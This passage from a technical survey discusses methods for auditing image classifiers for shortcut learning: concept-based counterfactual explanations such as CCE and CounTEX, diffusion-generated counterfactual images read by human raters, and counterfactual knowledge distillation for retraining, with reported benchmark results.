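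Abid and colleagues use "correctness" for what other researchers call validity, and their "validity" is closer to plausibility. It is a weak form of plausibility because the limits apply to each concept separately and would allow "snow" together with "bathtub". There is also no guarantee that any photograph has the shifted embedding. The penalties may stop the search before the prediction switches, so the auditor has to run the top part of the network on the result to check whether it switched.

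A better check is to change the photograph itself. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) did this for a related method, CounTEX, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*. A classifier had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and CounTEX gave "water" the highest score and "field" the lowest. When they replaced the background with water and left the animal unchanged, the classifier recognised the hippopotamus. Most of the training images of rhinoceroses showed fields.

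### Twenty planted correlations

To measure how well CCE finds a known fault, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers, each on 750 photographs of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, every photograph of one class also contained a particular concept. In the dog(snow) test, for example, every training photograph of a dog showed snow, so the classifier tended not to recognize dogs in photographs without it. They then ran CCE on each of 50 misclassified photographs of the affected class that lacked the planted concept, and checked whether that concept was among the three with the highest scores.

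| Method | Planted concept in top three | Typical rank of planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.9 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on control models | 4% | 32 |
| Random choice | 2% | 83 |

The percentages are averages over the 20 tests, and the ranks are averages of each test's median rank. CoCoX is a method from 2020 that also explains errors in terms of concepts. Its public code did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version and changed some parts, which makes the comparison less certain.

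The simpler version of CCE adds the maximum amount of one concept at a time and records how much the probability of the true class rises. It did almost as well as the full method, which did better in six tests, worse in seven and equally well in seven. Most of the full method's overall lead comes from dog(chair), where it scored 98% against 36%. But the simpler version can recommend adding a concept that is already in the picture. When the training photographs of dogs showed either water or a bed, it gave both concepts as the explanation for every error, even for a dog already standing in water. The full method lowered the score for water in that photograph.

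The planted correlations were a favourable case for CCE, because Abid and colleagues trained only the final layer of each network. The shortcut could therefore only be in the layer directly above the concept directions. That layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the embedding. If v<sub>y</sub> and v<sub>k</sub> are its weights for the true class and the wrongly predicted class, then adding w<sub>i</sub> units of concept i changes the gap between their scores by

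$$\Delta(s_y - s_k) = w_i\, \tilde{c}_i \cdot (v_y - v_k)$$

The image x does not appear in this formula, so for errors that share a true and a predicted class, mostly the same concepts will rank highest for every image, apart from those that the limits exclude. If fifty such errors are all explained by "snow", they are closer to one observation than to fifty. That observation is still useful because it concerns the weights that the model applies to all its inputs, but it does little to explain what went wrong in a particular photograph.

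How often CCE ranks a concept in its top three is a poor guide to how much the model's reliance on that concept hurts accuracy. In the elephant(building) test, on separate samples of 50 images, the classifier got 18% of elephants wrong with a building present and 28% without one. The missing building can hardly explain all of the errors on images without one, yet CCE ranked "building" in the top three for every error. In dog(grass), accuracy fell much further without the concept, from 96% to 56%, but CCE ranked "grass" in the top three for only 70% of the errors, the lowest figure of any test.

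Another experiment gives better evidence about individual errors, because the researchers knew the cause. Abid and colleagues gradually turned a photograph of a green apple grey until a different network, SqueezeNet, no longer recognised it as a Granny Smith. As the colour faded, the score for "greenness" rose. They repeated this with 25 apples, and most followed the same pattern.

### What the control models found

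A concept may also come up often in a model that has not been tampered with. Abid and colleagues therefore trained a control model on a random selection of the animal photographs, without a planted correlation, and ran CCE on it with the same test images. According to their main table, CCE ranked the tested concept among the top three in 4% of cases on average, although the separate results in the appendix average 6.7%. In 17 of the 20 tests, CCE never ranked the concept that high. The rate was 18% for cat(cabinet), 50% for dog(horse), and 66% for bird(water).

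An auditor who saw "water" near the top for two thirds of the control model's misclassified birds would probably suspect a shortcut. The model may have learned one, since birds and water often appear together in ordinary photographs. Or the direction for "water" may overlap with features of birds, as the direction for "horse" may overlap with features of dogs, which also have four legs and a muzzle. The control does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows how much of the result depends on the planted correlation. With the correlation planted, the share of errors with the concept near the top rises from 0% to 100% for dog(snow), but only from 66% to 96% for bird(water).

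The comparison with the control model is also imperfect, because the test images were errors of the classifiers with planted correlations. The control model may have classified many of them correctly, leaving little for CCE to correct. A share calculated from the control model's own errors would be easier to interpret and might be higher.

### One set of weights for many errors

Instead of explaining each error and then counting, the auditor can look for one set of weights that helps with all of them. Abid and colleagues call this batch mode. For N misclassified images they solve

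$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(y_i,\, t(b(x_i) + w\tilde{C})\big) + \alpha |w|_1 + \beta |w|_2$$

where the limits on w are the averages of the limits for the individual images. The result is a single list of concept scores for the whole batch. Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, take the other route and accumulate separate explanations into a global one.

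Real correlations are seldom as strict as in the first 20 tests, so Abid and colleagues also varied the share of training images that contained the planted concept. When they explained errors one at a time, CCE found the concept in a majority of the tests once that share reached about 20%. For batch mode, they plotted the concept's median rank against the same share and concluded that CCE identifies the concept as one of the major causes of the errors. These results are encouraging for audits because a shortcut may come from a fairly weak association in the data.

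In batch mode, the search minimises an average loss, which it can lower a great deal by making the model slightly less wrong about a few images where it was confidently mistaken. A concept can therefore rank high without the shared weights correcting most of the errors. The auditor should apply the weights to every image, report their coverage, and look at the images whose prediction doesn't switch. If half the dogs need "water" and the other half need "bed", the shared list will contain both, although no single dog needs both.

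A smaller problem is that an averaged limit can be wrong for individual images. Suppose the limit on added snow is 1.5 units for each of nine images without snow, and zero for a tenth that already has it. The shared limit is then 1.35, so the search may add up to 1.35 units of snow to the tenth image. This matters little if the images are alike, which is another reason to sort the errors by type first.

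### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to two medical models with no planted faults. The first assigns skin photographs to 114 conditions and was right about 20% of the time. They added eight concepts to the general bank, such as "dark skin type", "skin hair" and "zoom", most of them learned from 25 pairs of images. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 photographs of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and only 24 of dark skin. In 23 of 24 misclassified test photographs of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" had one of the three largest negative scores.

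The other model detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its training images came from one American hospital and all showed the chest from the front or back, while a second hospital also took X-rays from the side. Abid and colleagues took 150 side views that the model had misclassified from the second hospital's data. The concept "lateral view" had the largest negative score in all 150.

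These counts are high, but Abid and colleagues had selected the images because they had the attribute. CCE can remove a concept, by giving it a negative weight, only if the image already contains it. "Dark skin type" could therefore nearly always be removed from photographs of dark skin, whereas much of the general bank, which includes "airplane" and "chandelier", presumably could not. For the X-rays, there were only six clinical concepts. The results fit what a doctor would expect and show that CCE can confirm a fault someone already suspects, but not that it would have revealed the fault to someone who didn't suspect it.

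To test that, one would run CCE on all the errors for a condition, regardless of skin tone. Dark skin appeared in 24 of the 420 training photographs of allergic contact dermatitis. If the errors had the same mix, "dark skin type" would be unlikely to appear in more than about 6% of the explanations, and an auditor who ranked concepts by frequency might never notice it. She would have to compare subgroups or measure how often a concept appears among the images where it could apply.

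CCE also gave some irrelevant answers for skin photographs, such as "water" and "ashcan". Abid and colleagues suggest that these concepts' directions resemble skin textures that the bank has no name for, and that the user can easily discard them. Discarding "ashcan" may be reasonable, but an auditor who discards every odd concept will also discard odd shortcuts, which she is trying to find.

### Directions that shift or overlap

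The scores are only as reliable as the directions, which depend on the example images. Kim and colleagues twice drew 30 images for each concept from the CCE collections, using different random seeds, and compared the resulting directions. For "stripe" the cosine similarity between the two was 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, and such differences were common across the 170 concepts. When they ran CCE with each set of directions, the concept rankings agreed poorly. The directions may be more stable with more images (Abid and colleagues used 100), but an auditor should repeat this test with her own examples before she counts anything.

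Concepts that occur together are harder to separate. Many example images for "green" show grass, and nearly all grass is green. Kim and colleagues found that CCE gave "grass" a large negative score for a picture of a Granny Smith apple that contained no grass. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes this overlap to learning each concept's direction separately, using data in which the concepts are correlated. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples for a direction from one class, so that the direction for "snow" does not pick up features of the animals that usually stand in it.

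*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations in the audit images can make a concept seem important even to a classifier that could not have learned to rely on it. The researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a particular artefact, an inserted microscope lens, then audited it with photographs in which the lens appeared more and more often together with melanoma. One standard method scores a concept by how well it can be predicted from a layer's activations. Its importance score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total, and the scores from two methods based on concept activation vectors stayed high throughout. CCE was not tested, and it may do better because it scores a concept by its effect on the output. However, it gets its directions from the same kind of linear classifier as the activation-vector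 methods, so the audit images can distort its scores too.

*SwordBench* (2026) suggests two checks. The first is to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of directions, which would flag "green" and "grass" in advance. The second is to use pairs of images that differ only in one concept. If the auditor subtracts the direction for "snow" from the embedding of the snowy image, the prediction should match the one for the snowless image.

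### When the right concept is missing

CCE can only use concepts from its bank. Abid and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by removing the planted concept from the bank and rerunning the 20 tests. Without "snow", the top concepts for the misclassified dogs were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". Without "bed", they were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard".

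Abid and colleagues regard these answers as hints at the missing concept. The hint is clear for beds, and one can connect mountains to snow with hindsight. But an auditor who didn't know the answer might conclude that the model associates dogs with roads, collect photographs of dogs beside cars, and find that the model does no better on them. Without "building", the list for elephants was "horse", "cow", "pedestal", "car" and "bucket", which hardly suggests a building. The scores look the same whether or not the right concept is available, because the search returns the best combination of the concepts it has.

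An auditor can partly check the top concept by deleting it and solving again. If the loss hardly rises because "car" can replace "mountain", the errors fit both names about equally well, and the auditor should look for something they have in common. Deleting "snow" from a bank that contained it would presumably raise the loss more. A large rise does not show that the concept is right, however, because deleting a wrong concept with no close substitute would also raise the loss.

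ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, gives a more direct warning. It takes the variation in a layer's output across many images and divides it among all the concepts at once. Variation that several concepts could explain goes to the strongest of them. The shares satisfy

$$\sum_{k} \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

where the sum includes the true outcome as well as the concepts, and σ² is the share that none of them explains. For a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, 30 concepts and the person's real age left about 22% of the variation in the prediction unexplained. A large σ² may mean that a concept is missing, or that the network represents a listed concept in a form that a linear method can't capture. ICON cannot tell which, and it cannot name what is missing.

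### Building the bank automatically

A larger bank is less likely to lack the right concept, but collecting 200 example images for each concept soon becomes laborious. Much of the later work therefore uses text instead. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that gives a picture and a matching sentence similar embeddings. CounTEX gets the direction for "striped" by subtracting the text embedding of "a photo of object" from that of "a photo of striped object". A small network translates between CLIP's embeddings and those of the classifier being audited. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) applies the same approach to X-rays.

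Kim and colleagues compared CounTEX with CCE on animal and bird photographs. They scored each method from 0.5 (chance) to 1 according to how well it ranked the attributes that distinguish two classes. CounTEX scored 0.73 to 0.81, and CCE 0.58 to 0.71. But the attributes came from descriptions of the animals, not from the classifier. If a classifier tells polar bears from zebras by the ice, an explanation that mentions ice is right about the classifier but earns no credit on this test unless ice is one of the animals' listed attributes. The comparison is therefore of limited use for auditing shortcuts.

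*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* also derives its directions from captions, but instead of a weighted sum it produces a list of every smallest set of concepts whose removal from the embedding changes the prediction. When either of two concepts would be enough on its own, CCE's penalty on the weights may leave only one of them in the explanation, whereas the list contains both. The user still has to supply the vocabulary of concepts.

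A language model can also supply the vocabulary. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) builds a new bank for every image, following a procedure from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025). A language model describes the class in general, and a second model that can process images describes what is visible in the particular image. The method then shifts the embedding slightly towards each description and measures how much the class score rises. An earlier method chose the description most similar to the image. On ResNet18, shifting towards that description lowered the class score in 44% of cases, so a description can fit the image well and still have nothing to do with the prediction. For the 2026 method, the figure was 4%, but a low figure is expected because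 the method selects descriptions by how much they raise the score.

Such banks can omit concepts that an audit of errors needs. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the relevant fact is that there is no snow, but a description of the image will not mention snow, and a general description of dogs is unlikely to. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has the same limitation. To avoid invented or incomplete concepts, it uses a language model to write them from a collection of specialist texts about each class. This gives reliable descriptions of what a class looks like, but a shortcut is by definition something that does not belong to the class. An auditor could address this by having the language model list settings, objects and camera artefacts that might accompany the class in photographs.

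One can also find concepts in the data and name them afterwards. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries of a large dictionary. A person then interprets an entry by looking at the images that activate it most. If many photographs contain snow or a printed date, an entry may come to represent that feature even though nobody thought to list it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses learned directions to make counterfactuals inside a network. In two examples that start from a photograph of a driveway, removing one concept left the prediction unchanged. Adding another then changed it to an apartment building in one example and a runway in the other. Names given afterwards can be wrong, because a person who looks at twenty snowy mountains may call an entry "mountain"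 when it represents snow.

According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER starts from the classifier's errors. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones and retrieves sentences that match the difference. A language model then proposes attributes on which the classifier may wrongly rely. In the dog(snow) test, most of the correctly classified dogs would be standing in snow, so "snow" should come up even if nobody had put it in a concept bank. But LADDER only compares the two groups of images, without changing them. If the correctly classified dogs also happened to be larger in the frame, the language model might propose size as well, and the auditor would still have to change each attribute separately to find out which affects the prediction.

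## Reading counterfactual images across many cases

A search over a concept bank can only find concepts that someone put in it. If the auditor instead generates an altered photograph for each error and asks people what changed, those people can name things nobody thought to list. But they have to describe hundreds of image pairs consistently, and the generator may introduce some changes unrelated to the classifier.

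### How a classifier guides an image generator

Many recent methods use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to a photograph until the fine details disappear but the layout remains, then remove the noise in small steps. Without guidance, the result would look much like the original. To get a counterfactual, they adjust every step to raise the classifier's score for the target class.

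Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method of this kind called DiME. If z<sub>t</sub> is the noisy picture with t steps to go, DiME draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t} L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

The diffusion model supplies the mean μ and the variance Σ. The gradient of the loss L shifts the mean, and the loss has two parts:

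$$L = \lambda_c\, L_{class}\big(C(y \mid x_t)\big) + \lambda_p\, L_{perc}(x_t, x)$$

The first part is large when the classifier C gives the target class y a low probability, and the second is large when the picture looks different from the original x. Here x<sub>t</sub> is the clean picture that the diffusion model would produce from z<sub>t</sub> if it finished without guidance. DiME needs this clean picture because an ordinary classifier isn't trained on noisy images. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy pictures, only 20% of the results switched the prediction, compared with 98% for the full method. Producing the clean pictures takes a lot of computation, though, because DiME starts 60 steps from the end and has to finish the picture afresh at each step. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the network.

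The same experiment included a version that only added noise to the photograph and removed it again, with no guidance from the classifier. It still switched the prediction in 8.6% of cases. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that DiME failed to restore the exact shape of pendants and hands. An auditor who saw altered pendants in many pairs could easily mistake this side effect of adding and removing noise for evidence that the classifier uses pendants.

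A second classifier can also influence the counterfactual image. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, generated photographs of the retina with and without signs of diabetic eye disease. The gradients of an ordinary classifier tend to produce changes that people can hardly see. A classifier trained to withstand adversarial perturbations produces visible changes but is less accurate. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore projected the second classifier's gradient onto a cone around the first's, to limit how far the two directions could differ. This worked well for their purpose of making pictures to teach doctors and patients. In an audit, however, some of the visible changes might reflect what the second classifier has learned, so the auditor would want to check whether they recur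 without it.

Specialists could not tell the generated retinal photographs from real ones, but they could identify generated scans of the retina's layers more often than chance. Realistic images are easier to read. An earlier method for retinal photographs made diseased eyes look healthy by covering the damage with unnatural blood vessels. Someone comparing the original and altered photographs might have written down "more blood vessels" when the relevant change was the missing damage.

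### From pairs of pictures to a list of changes

Suppose a classifier meant to recognise smiles has labelled 300 portraits of smiling people "not smiling", and an auditor has a counterfactual for each. She could look through the pairs herself and note what stands out, but once she had noticed a darker background in three of them, she would probably start to see it in others.

A better procedure has two rounds. In the first, two or three people separately describe the changes in 50 of the pairs in their own words. One may write "whiter teeth" and another "mouth opened" or "bigger grin". The auditor merges these descriptions into an agreed vocabulary, with a definition and an example for each term, and adds "other" for anything that doesn't fit. In the second round, the readers separately mark which of the listed changes appear in each of the remaining 250 pairs, and in which direction. The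 auditor calculates the frequencies from the second round only, because the vocabulary came from the first 50 pairs and is bound to fit them well.

The readers should not know which picture is the original or which class the counterfactual was meant to reach. If they know the target is "smiling", they will look at the mouth. The auditor can also mix in pairs in which the second picture is an unguided reconstruction. If readers mark "different earrings" as often in those pairs as in the counterfactual pairs, the change comes from the generator.

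How finely to divide the vocabulary is a matter of judgement. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise blond hair on photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. The paper calls the spurious feature "male", but the counterfactuals it shows add or remove makeup. A reader with only "looks more masculine" on the list might tick that or write "makeup" under "other", which would split the count. It is safer to record the narrow description and group the terms later, because a tick beside "looks more masculine" doesn't record that the makeup changed.

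To find out whether the readers are seeing the same things, the auditor measures their agreement. The plain percentage is misleading when a change is uncommon, because two people who rarely tick a box will agree most of the time whatever they see. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of pairs on which two readers agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each marked pairs at random at their own usual rate. Suppose each reader marks "darker background" in 20 of 100 pairs, but they overlap on only 10. They agree on 80 pairs, the 10 that both marked and the 70 that neither did. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. That is poor for a judgement about whether a background got darker. Either the definition is unclear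 or the change is too faint to count, and the auditor should find out which before using the number.

### Dermatologists, and programs that help with the reading

Alex DeGrave and colleagues published the best-known audit of this kind in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from conditions that resemble it. They generated counterfactual images for each classifier, and dermatologists identified the medically meaningful features that had changed. Some features that changed repeatedly were ones a dermatologist would want a classifier to use, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

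Colour balance depends largely on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that responds to it could classify the same patient differently in two clinics. A reading form based only on the signs doctors use to diagnose melanoma would have had no place to record it. But the dermatologists were still needed, because someone without their training could not have said which changes within the lesion were legitimate.

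StylEx, which Oran Lang and colleagues at Google presented in 2021, reduces how many images people have to compare. It uses the classifier's output in training the generator, so that the generator's adjustable settings capture features that matter to the classifier. It then looks for individual settings that shift the prediction across many images. People see several photographs with the same setting turned up or down and name the one change, instead of comparing hundreds of unrelated pairs. In 2024, Lang and colleagues applied the approach to retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays, and asked a panel from several disciplines to interpret the results. Some of the attributes were known signs of disease, while others probably came from the way the data had been collected. Naming is still the weak point, because if one setting makes an eyelid droop and also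 darkens the lashes, the panel may name whichever change it finds easier to explain.

GIFT, by Éloi Zablocki and colleagues, uses language models to interpret the counterfactual images. One model that can process images describes how each photograph differs from its counterfactual, and another condenses the descriptions into general statements about the classifier. GIFT then tests each statement by editing the feature in images and measuring the effect on the classifier's decision, because a language model can always produce a plausible summary, even of differences that have nothing in common. The test cannot reveal a change that the first model failed to describe, since GIFT tests only statements drawn from the descriptions.

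### Attributes that change together

Adding unguided reconstructions exposes changes that the generator makes regardless of the target, but not changes that it makes only when moving towards the target class. For example, people who smile in photographs tend to have raised cheeks and narrowed eyes as well. A generator trained on such photographs may change all three features even when the classifier responds only to the mouth, because smiling mouths with flat cheeks are rare in its training data. All the readers will then report raised cheeks.

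Jeanneret and colleagues found a related problem when evaluating their counterfactuals. A common measure counts how many facial attributes change between the original and the counterfactual, and treats fewer changes as better. They point out that if the classifier has learned to use several correlated attributes, a faithful explanation should change all of them, but a method that edits only the main one will score better while hiding the classifier's use of the others.

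Their alternative, the correlation difference, compares the changes with the correlations in the data. For each image x, a second classifier O, which they call the oracle, judges whether attribute a is present before and after the counterfactual method M<sub>q</sub> changes the target attribute q:

$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) - O_a(x)$$

The value is 1 if the attribute appeared, −1 if it disappeared and 0 if nothing changed. Across many images one can then calculate how strongly changes in a go together with changes in q. If that correlation is c<sup>M</sup><sub>qa</sub>, and the correlation between the two attributes in the dataset's labels is c<sub>qa</sub>, the measure is

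$$CD = \sum_a |c_{qa} - c^M_{qa}|$$

On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, DiME scored 2.30 on the newer measure and an earlier method, DiVE, scored 2.36, where lower is better. DiME had seemed clearly better on the older measure, which counts changed attributes, because it changed an average of 3.7 per portrait while DiVE changed 4.6.

This measure is a problem for audits because its target value, c<sub>qa</sub>, does not take into account the classifier being explained. Suppose smiling and raised cheeks are strongly correlated in the photographs, but a particular classifier looks only at the mouth. A method that always raises the cheeks together with the mouth would do well on the correlation difference but mislead the auditor about this classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the entanglement to the dataset and do not claim that the generator causes it. But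 the generator learned from the same kind of photographs, so a recurring change could come from either the classifier or the generator, and the measure cannot distinguish between them.

The oracle has the same weakness because it also learned its attributes from correlated labels. It may report raised cheeks partly because the image shows a smile. This is a reason to be cautious about any automatic reader, including the language models in GIFT.

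### True and false counterfactuals

Once readers agree on what changed, someone has to decide whether it was a legitimate reason for a different prediction. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, call a counterfactual true if it switches the prediction by altering a feature that properly determines the class, and false if it does so by altering a spurious one. Both kinds are valid in the sense that they switch the prediction. For example, when a classifier changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the counterfactual is true if the lips now curve upwards, and false if the face is the same and a copyright tag in the corner has become darker.

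Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses this distinction to repair the classifier. Bender and colleagues generate counterfactuals for the training images and show each pair to a teacher, either a human expert or another model. The teacher decides whether the altered picture really belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, they add it to the training data with its original label. This adds photographs of unsmiling people with dark tags, labelled "not smiling", which were almost absent before. They then retrain the classifier and can repeat the process.

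The published versions differ in how they treat true counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues describe adding them with the new label, but their algorithm adds only the false ones. Hackstein and Bender add both. The *Reproducibility study* discussed below discards the true ones, on the grounds that they mostly resemble images already common in the training data.

Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. Bender and colleagues use it to decide which version of the classifier to keep, but an auditor could use it without retraining the classifier. If a teacher rejects 70% of the counterfactuals from a random sample, the classifier's decisions often depend on something they shouldn't. The rejected pairs are also the ones worth reading closely.

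However, the teacher's question needs rewording for an audit of errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a smiling woman "not smiling" because her photograph has only a faint tag. Her counterfactual darkens the tag, and the classifier now labels her "smiling". A teacher who is asked whether the new picture shows a smile will say yes, because both pictures do, and the false counterfactual is wrongly accepted as true. With misclassified images, the target class is already the correct one, so the teacher has to compare the two pictures and judge the change between them.

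### What retraining achieved

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. The simplest, Squares, contains artificial images of a small square, which the classifier should sort by the brightness of the square, not the background. Two use celebrity portraits. In one, the classifier should recognise smiles, but the opacity of a copyright tag is correlated with the label. In the other, it should recognise blond hair, which is correlated with the person's sex. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without cancer from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts. The fifth contains 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles, which the classifier should label as primordial or growing by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the images correctly.

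*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* repeated the comparison in 2026 with more settings. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in each class share one value of the spurious feature, so a dataset of 1,000 has 10 exceptions per class. In the asymmetric versions, only one class is skewed. Each score below is the average of the accuracies in four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would score 50%.

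| Dataset | Before correction | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
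| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings. The competing methods either give more weight to the rare groups in training or suppress the direction inside the network that represents the spurious feature. For these results, they received correct labels for which images had the spurious feature, while CFKD received none, which Bender and colleagues regard as a handicap for CFKD.

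But CFKD had an advantage that may matter more, because in nearly all the experiments its teacher was a model trained on images without the spurious correlation. Information from unbiased data therefore reached the classifier through the teacher's labels, and someone who had such data could train on it directly. The teacher model stands in for a human expert, so the scores show how well CFKD can work if the expert is about as reliable as that model. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on Squares, with a correlation of 0.6 instead of the 0.96 used in the main experiments. The human's labels improved the classifier, though somewhat less than the model's did. Randomly assigned labels reduced it to chance performance, so the extra images alone do not explain the improvement.

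Better accuracy after retraining is also weak evidence that the counterfactuals had uncovered a shortcut. CFKD improved classifiers even when Bender and colleagues had introduced no spurious correlation. They suggest that it removed the influence of spurious features they didn't know about, which is possible. But the classifier had also received additional images labelled by a better-trained model, which might improve accuracy even if there were no shortcut.

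Hackstein and Bender studied datasets in which one class is rare, because a classifier that has seen only a few examples of a class can easily pick up something they share by accident. An irrelevant feature that half of all images have will be the same in all n examples of the rare class with probability 2<sup>1−n</sup>, or about 6% for five examples. With hundreds of irrelevant features, a few such coincidences are almost certain. With 100 examples of the rare class and ten times as many of the other, CFKD raised the F1 score, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of rare-class predictions that are correct, from 77.6% to 89.6% for smiles and from 87.8% to 92.0% for Camelyon17. With 200 examples and a ratio of 30 to 1, the Camelyon17 score stayed at 91.5%. Hackstein and Bender also didn't test what happens when the same teacher labels ordinary new images, so their results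 don't show how much the counterfactuals themselves contributed.

The images give more direct evidence. In the examples that Bender and colleagues show, the features that the counterfactuals changed were different after retraining. They went from the background of the squares to the brightness of the square, from the copyright tag to the facial expression, from makeup to hair colour, and from the size of the follicle to the cells. One would expect this shift if the classifier had stopped relying on the spurious feature. The evidence would be more convincing if independent readers had counted the changes over a random sample of pairs.

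### The choice of generator and the failure on Camelyon17

CFKD uses a counterfactual method called SCE, from the same research group. SCE trains a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly, tries to change one feature at a time, and blocks features it has already used when it makes another counterfactual for the same image. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with other methods, the results were often much worse.

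| Counterfactual method | Smiling | Squares | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 51.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| SCE | 79.6% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| ACE | 79.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| DiME | 62.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 60.6% | 88.1% | 50.8% |

The original classifier for Squares depended almost entirely on the background, yet retraining with ACE or DiME had no effect. ACE did nearly as well as SCE on the smiling portraits, where the spurious feature was a small tag. Bender and colleagues say that some of the older methods favour features that occupy few pixels, which would fit these results, since a tag covers far fewer pixels than a background. If so, an auditor using ACE might see the tag recur in hundreds of portraits and find nothing wrong with the squares, although both classifiers had equally serious faults. The absence of a recurring spurious change is therefore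 weak evidence that a classifier is sound, unless the auditor has checked that her generator can make such a change.

The *Reproducibility study* is not an independent test of CFKD. Both of its authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and the CFKD scores are identical in the five settings that both papers cover, though some scores for the other methods changed. On the follicle images, one competitor's score rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, which reduced CFKD's lead over it from more than ten points to about one. Only a tenth of the follicle images were available for testing, and only 117 in the whole dataset show small growing follicles, so one or two test images could account for the remaining gap.

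Average accuracy can also hide a group on which the model still does badly. After CFKD, accuracy in the worst group of the symmetric smiling data rose from 7% to 51%, which still leaves the classifier wrong on about half of those portraits. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, average accuracy didn't change, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

The attempt to explain that last failure shows that reading counterfactual images can require expertise in the subject. Some of the counterfactuals seemed to alter the cells, and others mainly altered the colour. The pictures looked plausible, and the changes did not look like random noise. But the researchers had no training in pathology, so they could not tell whether the pictures were realistic or which class they belonged to, and they did not know what to fix. An auditor in their position could still have counted the colour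 changes, but could not have assessed the legitimate changes.

The study also tested SpRAy, a method that looks for spurious features without counterfactuals. SpRAy makes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each part contributed to the prediction, and groups similar heatmaps. A person then decides whether each group reflects a sound strategy or a shortcut. The method worked almost perfectly on Squares, but produced no usable groups for blond hair. In the symmetric smiling data, it picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque tag, but only 6 of them had one. Sometimes it found patterns that nobody was looking for. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar, which occurred in only one class in that sample, and portraits by background colour. The study counted these as failures because they weren't the planted feature, but an auditor who didn't know what to expect might have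 found both useful.

### Would readers notice a fault they did not suspect?

All of this assumes that people draw the right conclusions from counterfactual images, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey which found that researchers had tested only about 7% of counterfactual methods on users. Many of the user tests they review used tabular data and tested whether explanations affected people's behaviour at all.

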